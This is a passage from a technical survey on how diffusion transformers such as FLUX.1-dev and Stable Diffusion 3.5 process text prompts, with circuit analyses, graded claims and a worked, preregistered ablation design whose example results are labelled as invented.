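Most findings about blocks show where something happens but not how. A circuit account describes how components act on each other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this kind of research, contrasts this with describing features in isolation. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) worked out a circuit account for prompts such as "red square above blue circle".

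One study trained small diffusion transformers from scratch on 10,000 pictures of two coloured shapes on a grey background. The largest had 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and the text entered through cross-attention. In one version, each word had a fixed random vector plus a code for its position in the sentence, so any understanding of "above" had to come from the diffusion transformer. The study's proposed explanation of how this version works has three steps.

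1. In layer 2, head 8 compares the relation word with the position of each image token. For "above", the match is strongest at the top of the picture and fades towards the bottom.
2. The head writes a tag into the image tokens that match, which marks where the first object belongs.
3. In layer 4, head 3, the tagged tokens attend to the word for the first object's shape and take in its features.

To find the heads, they grouped the tokens into categories, such as "relation word" and "first object", and averaged the attention between categories over the denoising steps. This reduced more than 10 million attention maps to one number per head. They could then check the first step from the weights alone. If $e_p$ is the code for position $p$ and $r$ is the vector for the relation word, the match is

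$$s(p) = (W_q\, e_p)^{\top}(W_k\, r)$$

where $W_q$ and $W_k$ are the head's query and key matrices. Plotted over the picture, $s(p)$ gave the gradient that the account requires.

They also intervened on both heads. Removing the first head's attention to relation words reduced the share of pictures with the right relation from 67% to 33%. Removing the second head's attention to the object words reduced the share with the right shapes from 90% to 76%. As a control, they did the same to other heads, which are the same size, and it had little effect. To test the link between the heads, they fed the first head's output, together with the position codes, directly into the second. The tagged positions then attended to "square", but without the tag hardly any pattern appeared.

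This is much better evidence for a mechanism than an ablation alone, because each step leads to its own prediction. But the circuit isn't complete. If guessing gives the right relation one time in eight, removing the first head eliminated about 62% of the accuracy above chance, so other components must supply the rest or compensate. Most pictures also kept the right shapes without the second head. The evidence for the transfer of the tag comes from measurements of attention, not from finished pictures.

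The specificity of the two heads is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers cut one head off from the relation words and the other from the object words, so we would expect the first to affect relations and the second to affect shapes whatever the heads do. Cutting each head off from each kind of word would be a fairer test. Causal scrubbing would also be feasible in a model this small. It would replace the first head's output with its output for another prompt with the same relation, and give all heads outside the circuit activations from arbitrary prompts.

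### Same behaviour, different circuit

Wang, Fan and Pan trained a second version with the text encoder T5, whose vectors for each word also contain information from the rest of the sentence. The two versions produced the right relation in 84% and 81% of pictures when given the trained wording. But with T5, masking the relation word hardly changed the accuracy for relations, while masking the second shape word cut it by 50%. T5 had already encoded the relation in the vector for "circle", and the diffusion transformer got it from that vector.

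They confirmed this by subtracting the direction for "lower left" from the second shape word's vector and adding three times the direction for "lower right". The objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours.

The account also explains an odd failure. Adding "the" before the second object cut the T5 version's accuracy from 81% to 50%, but left the other version's at 86%. The extra word shifted the vector for the second object towards the left-hand relations, and the first object ended up too far left, by an average of 34 pixels in a picture 128 pixels wide. The researchers looked for this explanation after seeing the failure, but an error in another direction would have contradicted it.

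Relation heads appeared in the three larger sizes of the random-vector model. The smallest size had none and almost never got the relation right. With CLIP as the text encoder, two heads in layer 0 did a similar job. Because this kind of head recurred in different locations, a replication that looked only at layer 2, head 8 would have failed.

The results are much weaker in PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained model, where only 8 of 30 object pairs gave usable accuracy. Masking words in a single prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", suggested that the spatial information was mostly in the relation word, though PixArt-Sigma also uses T5. Screening the weights identified three heads, but they remain candidates because the paper reports no ablation of them.

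### Dropping the text from early blocks

Results can also fail to transfer between tasks. In *TReFT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) adapted Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to turn photographs of horses into zebras in a single step, and removed the text branch from the early blocks to save time. FID measures how far the generated pictures are, as a group, from real photographs of zebras, so lower is better.

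| Blocks without text, out of 38 | FID | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.3 | 157 ms |
| First 18 | 38.1 | 132 ms |
| First 24 | 40.8 | 124 ms |
| First 30 | 42.2 | 116 ms |
| All 38 | 46.1 | 101 ms |

Removing the text from the first 18 blocks did no measurable harm. *TexTailor* tested models including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and found that muting the text usually did the most damage in roughly the first 20 blocks, but the two results are compatible.

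The photograph already supplies the layout, the background and an animal of about the right shape. Text-to-image generation has to form all of this from noise, and the prompt influences it from the start. The instruction is also the same for every horse, so the network can learn to draw stripes without using it. Even with no text branch in any block, the network achieved an FID of 46.1, far better than the 74.9 of CycleGAN, an older method for the same task.

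Li, Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned the model, so the result, as with pruning, is weak evidence of what the original model uses.

They noticed that activations changed little in the first 30 blocks and that the horse turned into a zebra in the last eight. They hypothesize that early blocks extract features from the photograph and later blocks change it according to the text. Their table only partly supports this. If the first 30 blocks made no use of the text, removing it there should not have raised FID, but FID rose by almost four points. To test whether the hypothesis extends to text-to-image generation, one could remove the text branch from the original model, without retraining, and generate pictures from noise with varied prompts.

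### Models with closed weights

Outsiders can add "the" to a prompt for FLUX.1-pro and see whether the objects move, but results from the small models suggest that this test reveals little about how a model works internally. The small models with random vectors and with CLIP both handled changed wording fairly well, even though one read the relation from the relation word and the other from the second shape word.

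A result from an open-weight model can support a conditional claim about a closed relative, such as "if FLUX.1-pro divides work among its blocks as FLUX.1-dev does, this block matters in it too". Only someone with access to FLUX.1-pro's weights can test the condition. The developer could run the ablations and publish the results, or let outside researchers run them.

### Eight claims graded

Each grade below applies to the claim as worded in the table, not to the whole paper it comes from. "Good" means the evidence rules out the main rival explanations within the stated scope, "fair" means an important rival remains, and "weak" means the evidence hardly bears on the claim. None of the eight claims has passed all seven checks.

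| Claim | Kind of claim | Checks passed | Missing or failed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten blocks of FLUX.1-dev matter most (Avrahami and colleagues) | Importance | Comparison with all other blocks; four similarity scores agree on eight of the ten | Second kind of ablation | Good for eight blocks, weak for 25 and 28 |
| Self-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 reveal where the main object is (Chen and colleagues) | Decodability | New pictures; randomised weights; editing the activations moved the object | Tests of single layers | Good |
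| Layers 55–57 of SDXL control written words (Staniszewski and colleagues) | Necessity, sufficiency, specificity | Comparison with other layers; a different scene in the inserted prompt; similar layers in two other models | Second kind of intervention | Good |
| The block up.0.1 of SDXL controls style (*InstantStyle*, B-LoRA and others) | Sufficiency, specificity | Several methods agree | Blind ratings; equal interventions on other blocks | Fair |
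| Stable Diffusion 3 can match prompts without the most-attended token in layer 12 (Wu and Summa) | Necessity, denied | Equivalence margin; two kinds of suppression; similar result in SDXL | Suppression in all layers; detailed scoring of objects | Good for average CLIP-T |
| The weights found by NeMo store memorised pictures | Mechanism | Original captions | Failed with new embeddings | Refuted |
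| Two heads place objects in a small diffusion transformer (Wang, Fan and Pan) | Mechanism | Comparison with other heads; transfer of the tag; relation heads in three model sizes | Causal scrubbing; ablation in a pretrained model | Fair |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 hardly needs text in its first 18 blocks (based on *TReFT*) | Necessity, denied | Horse-to-zebra translation after fine-tuning | Varied prompts; generation from noise; a test without retraining | Weak outside that task |

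## A full test worked through: block 18 of FLUX.1-dev

Block 18 of FLUX.1-dev is one of the eight blocks whose importance is well supported, but nobody has established why it matters. Li and colleagues saw performance drop sharply when they removed it, and they suggested two possible reasons but tested neither. The block may mark the boundary between the double-stream and single-stream blocks, or it may be vital for rendering the meaning of the prompt. The design below would test both, along with a third possibility, that performance drops only because bypassing the block gives later blocks abnormal inputs.

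### Which block it is

Li and colleagues write "the 18th block", which almost certainly means block 18, counting from 0. Their settings number the blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 0 to 37 and those of Qwen-Image from 0 to 59. (For FLUX they list 0 to 57, presumably a slip for 0 to 56, since the model has 57 blocks.) If they had counted from 1, the 18th block would be block 17. Counting from 0, block 18 is the last block with separate weights for text and image, and the weights are shared from block 19 onward.

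The earlier sweep by Avrahami and colleagues, which also numbers blocks from 0, fits this reading. Block 18 ranked fourth most vital under all four similarity scores, behind blocks 0, 1 and 2. Block 17 ranked between fifth and tenth, and block 19 never made the top ten. The two sweeps used different prompts and different numbers of denoising steps (15 and 28), so the result doesn't depend on one set-up. But both sweeps bypassed blocks, so any side effect of bypassing would appear in both.

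### Three explanations

Block 18, the last double-stream block, might convert the tokens into a form that suits the shared weights of the later blocks, without adding any information about the prompt. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) found that the length of FLUX.1's text vectors jumps at this block, which offers some support for this explanation.

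Block 18 might add information that later blocks need about what the prompt asks for. This would fit the changes in subject and structure that Avrahami and colleagues saw when they bypassed the block.

**Abnormal input.** Part of the block's update might be the same for every prompt. Later blocks would always have received this part during training, so they might work badly without it even if it carries no information about the picture.

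The jump in length also fits this explanation, but length alone can't cause the damage, because each block normalises its input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a study of language models, points out that this normalisation makes a vector's direction matter far more than its length.

The jump would matter if it came from a few features. Suppose all 3,072 features of a vector have size 1 and block 18 raises one of them to 200. The vector's length grows from about 55 to about 207, so normalisation shrinks the other features to about a quarter of the size they would otherwise have. Without block 18, block 19 would receive those features almost four times as large as in training.

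The boundary and abnormal-input explanations would both be true if the translation just added the same vector to every token. I therefore use "boundary" only for a translation that depends on what each token contains.

It seems less likely that layer 18 uses position to place things, because Wei and colleagues found that altering the position codes there changed the picture relatively little.

### Comparison with models that have no boundary

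A single block can stand out even when the block type doesn't change. All 38 blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large have separate weights for text and image, yet Li and colleagues saw a similar drop when they removed block 35. Carter, in *Layer-wise Analysis of SD3.5 Large*, found that the same block rotated the image vectors the most, although his published code seems to measure only one token per image.

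This weakens the boundary explanation for FLUX but doesn't refute it, because the two blocks may matter for different reasons. Block 35 is the third from last, so its closest counterparts in FLUX may be the vital blocks 53, 54 and 56. Carter guesses that late layers with large changes unpack the model's internal representation for the output, which wouldn't apply to block 18, a third of the way through FLUX.

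Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is a better comparison for depth. Apart from block 0, its vital blocks are 7, 8 and 9 out of 24, which are also about a third of the way through. Bypassing them severely distorted the pictures. The block type doesn't change at that depth either.

Research on language models suggests how bypassing block 35 could give later blocks abnormal inputs. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes early blocks that add extreme values to a few features and late blocks that cancel them. Bypassing a cancelling block would leave the extreme values in the rest of the network. It is uncertain whether this happens in Stable Diffusion 3.5, because *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) found extreme values in all its layers, so if block 35 cancels them, it does so only partly.

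### What each explanation predicts

Bypass needs no further description, but the other tests involve some choices.

For mean replacement, the researcher averages the block's update over 200 pictures from separate prompts, taking one average for each denoising step and token position. Each step needs its own average because extreme values can change with the noise level (in Stable Diffusion 3.5 they grow steadily as the noise falls). FLUX also has attention sinks at fixed positions, which may have unusually large values that an average across positions would spread over all the other tokens.

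For the prompt swap, the researcher takes the text keys and values from a run with a different prompt and inserts them only into block 18's attention, as Staniszewski and colleagues did for written words.

The researcher trains a linear probe to read the colour of the prompt's main object from the tokens entering block 18, using some objects for training and others for testing. The researcher then trains a new probe on the tokens leaving the block and also tests the old probe on them. Before testing the old probe, the researcher subtracts the block's average update and rescales the vectors to the length they had on entering the block, so that a constant shift or a change in length can't make the probe fail. Text and image tokens get separate probes.

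| Test | Boundary | Meaning | Abnormal input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass block 18 | Large loss | Large loss | Large loss |
| Mean replacement at block 18 | Large loss | Large loss | Negligible loss |
| Prompt swap at block 18 alone | Negligible loss | Large loss | Negligible loss |
| Bypass and mean replacement at blocks 17 and 19 | Much smaller losses than at 18 | No firm prediction | Mean replacement repairs any loss from bypass |
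| New probe after block 18 | As accurate as before | More accurate | As accurate as before |
| Old probe after block 18 | Fails | Works | Works |

All three explanations predict a large loss from bypass, which is why two bypass sweeps couldn't decide between them.

The prompt swap is better at confirming the meaning explanation than at excluding it. The other 56 blocks still use the original prompt, and the swap doesn't directly change what the text tokens' feed-forward layer receives from the residual connection. A block could add meaning through that layer and still respond little to the swap. The new probe on the text tokens partly covers this case.

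Block 17 is a fairer comparison than block 19 because it has the same design and size as block 18. Block 19 has less than half as many weights, so a smaller loss there could be due to its size alone.

### A two-stage design and its cost

The first stage screens all 57 blocks by bypassing each in turn, using 20 prompts and two seeds. This takes 2,280 ablated pictures and 40 originals. At the speeds Li and colleagues measured, generating them would take 8.4 hours on an H100 or 23.7 hours on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Their timings seem to come from runs of at least 50 steps, because they list skipping part of the guidance at steps up to number 50 and beyond. The 28 steps used in their sweep should therefore take less time.

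The screen checks whether the researcher's code reproduces the original observation. It can detect only large differences. If the spread that Avrahami and colleagues list for block 18 (0.146) is a standard deviation, the block's average similarity over 20 prompts has a standard error of about 0.03. If block 18 isn't among the ten blocks with the lowest DINOv2 similarity, the researcher should stop and report that the observation didn't replicate.

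The second stage uses 500 new prompts with two seeds each, or 1,000 pictures per condition. The conditions for FLUX are:

- the original prompt, with no intervention
- the replacement prompt in every block, which supplies the keys and values for the swaps and shows how far a complete swap lowers the score
- bypass, mean replacement and prompt swap at each of blocks 17, 18 and 19.

These 11 conditions require 11,000 pictures, which take 40 hours to generate on an H100. The probes use activations from the original runs, so they need no extra pictures.

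The researcher also runs Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large unmodified, with block 35 bypassed, and with mean replacement at block 35. This model uses classifier-free guidance, so the researcher applies each intervention in both the prompted and the unprompted pass, using a separate mean for each pass. Each picture should take about a third more computation than one from FLUX at 28 steps, based on the number of weights multiplied by the number of passes, so these 3,000 pictures add roughly 15 hours. The whole study fits into three days on one H100.

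### Measures, margins and decision rules

The researcher should write down the following choices, with a date, before starting the second stage.

The main measure is a content score. Each prompt names two objects, a colour and a spatial relation, as in "a red car to the left of a dog". A vision-language model answers three yes-or-no questions per picture, about the objects, the colour and the relation, and the score is the share of answers that match the prompt. The replacement prompt changes all three. The researcher also reports DINOv2 similarity, but it doesn't affect the decision. Someone who doesn't know which condition produced each picture looks at 50 random pictures per condition, to catch cases where the automatic answers are wrong.

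A loss counts as large if its whole 95% interval is above 10 percentage points, and as negligible if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. Any other result is undecided. The same margins apply to changes in probe accuracy.

Whether 500 prompts are enough depends on how much the loss varies between prompts. If the screen gives a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval is

$$\pm 1.96 \times \frac{30}{\sqrt{500}} \approx \pm 2.6 \text{ points}$$

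and a true loss of zero will count as negligible about nine times in ten. If the standard deviation turns out much larger, the researcher should add prompts before starting, not after seeing the results.

Two entries in the table of predictions compare blocks. "Much smaller losses" means that the loss at block 18 is more than 10 points greater than the loss at each neighbour, for both bypass and mean replacement. The old probe "fails" if it loses over 10 points more across block 18 than across each neighbour. In both cases, the whole interval for the difference has to be above 10.

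The study supports an explanation only if every prediction in that explanation's column holds. It counts against the explanation if any result is clearly the opposite of what the column predicts, such as a negligible loss instead of a large one.

Neither rule needs a Bonferroni correction. Requiring several results at once makes false support less likely. A single wrong result can cause a false rejection, but only if a true loss above 10 points is measured as negligible or a true loss below 5 points is measured as large. With intervals of about ±3 points, either mistake would require an error of at least 8 points, or about five standard errors.

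### An invented result that favours the boundary

All numbers in this table are invented. Each has an interval of ±3 points, and differences between two blocks have an interval of ±4.

| | Block 17 | Block 18 | Block 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after bypass | 9 | 31 | 4 |
| Loss after mean replacement | 6 | 24 | 2 |
| Loss after prompt swap | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy of new probe, change across the block | +1 | +1 | 0 |
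| Accuracy of old probe, change across the block | −5 | −38 | −6 |

Mean replacement recovers only 7 of the 31 points lost at block 18, which counts against the abnormal-input explanation. The prompt swap has a negligible effect and the new probe is no more accurate than before, which counts against the meaning explanation. Every prediction of the boundary explanation holds. Bypass and mean replacement each lose at least 18 points more at block 18 than at its neighbours. The old probe loses at least 32 points more across block 18 than across the others, although a new probe can still read the colour.

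The strongest sentence this would justify is:

> On 500 prompts about objects, colours and positions, block 18 of FLUX.1-dev changes how tokens encode an object's colour much more than blocks 17 and 19 do. Replacing block 18's update with an average lowers the content score on these prompts by 21 to 27 points.

The sentence doesn't say why the form changes. The results are consistent with block 18 changing it to suit the shared weights that follow, but FLUX.1-dev switches to shared weights only once, so the results can't separate the effect of the switch from that of the block's depth. Testing a model that switches at a different depth would help distinguish the two.

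The comparison with Stable Diffusion 3.5 also affects how far to trust the boundary explanation. Suppose bypassing block 35 lowers the score by 27 points but mean replacement lowers it by only 2. Block 35 would then stand out because of abnormal inputs, and this would not be evidence against a boundary effect in FLUX. If mean replacement instead lowered the score by 25 points and an old probe also failed there, a translation could evidently happen without a boundary.

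### An invented result that settles little

These numbers are also invented, with the same intervals.

| | Block 17 | Block 18 | Block 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after bypass | 16 | 29 | 5 |
| Loss after mean replacement | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Loss after prompt swap | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Accuracy of new probe, change across the block | +2 | +4 | +1 |
| Accuracy of old probe, change across the block | −12 | −22 | −13 |

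Under the rules, nearly every result is undecided, even though block 18 again has the largest value in every row. A researcher could easily present that pattern as support for a preferred explanation. The loss after mean replacement could be anywhere from 9 to 15 points, so it is neither clearly large nor negligible. The effect of the prompt swap (3 to 9) and the gain from the new probe (1 to 7) are undecided for the same reason. The old probe loses 10 points more across block 18 than across block 17, with an interval from 6 to 14.

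The strongest justified sentence is:

> On these prompts, bypassing block 18 of FLUX.1-dev lowers the content score by 26 to 32 points, and using the block's average update instead recovers 13 to 21 of those points.

This is still useful. The average contains no information about the particular prompt, so part of the drop in the original sweep would have come from abnormal inputs. Bypass would therefore have overstated how much the block contributes to meaning.

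Running four times as many prompts would halve the width of the intervals. The loss after mean replacement would then count as large, but the effect of the prompt swap, at 4.5 to 7.5 points, would still fall between the margins. The block may contribute a little to many functions.

A better next step is to bypass the text update alone and then the image update alone, which is possible because the block has separate weights for text and image tokens. If nearly all the loss came from the text update, the researcher could then check whether the few features behind the jump in length are responsible.

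A further step would be to trace the mechanism with the method from *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The method needs separate feed-forward layers for text and image, so it is better suited to tracing what leads into block 18 than what the single-stream blocks do with its output.

### Checklist for judging another group's claim

1. Which model and version is the claim about, and does the block count start at 0 or 1?
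2. Does the headline claim more than the test can show? Bypass can show that a block matters, but not what it does.
3. What took the place of the block's update, at which denoising steps, and in which guidance passes?
4. Does the score measure the named attribute, or only how much the picture changed? Did anyone look at the pictures?
5. What happened when the researchers did the same to neighbouring blocks, or to random blocks of equal size?
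6. Did they choose the block and the margins before they saw the test prompts?
7. If they report no effect, is the interval narrow enough to exclude one that would matter?
8. Which other explanation predicts the same numbers, and did any test give it a chance to win?
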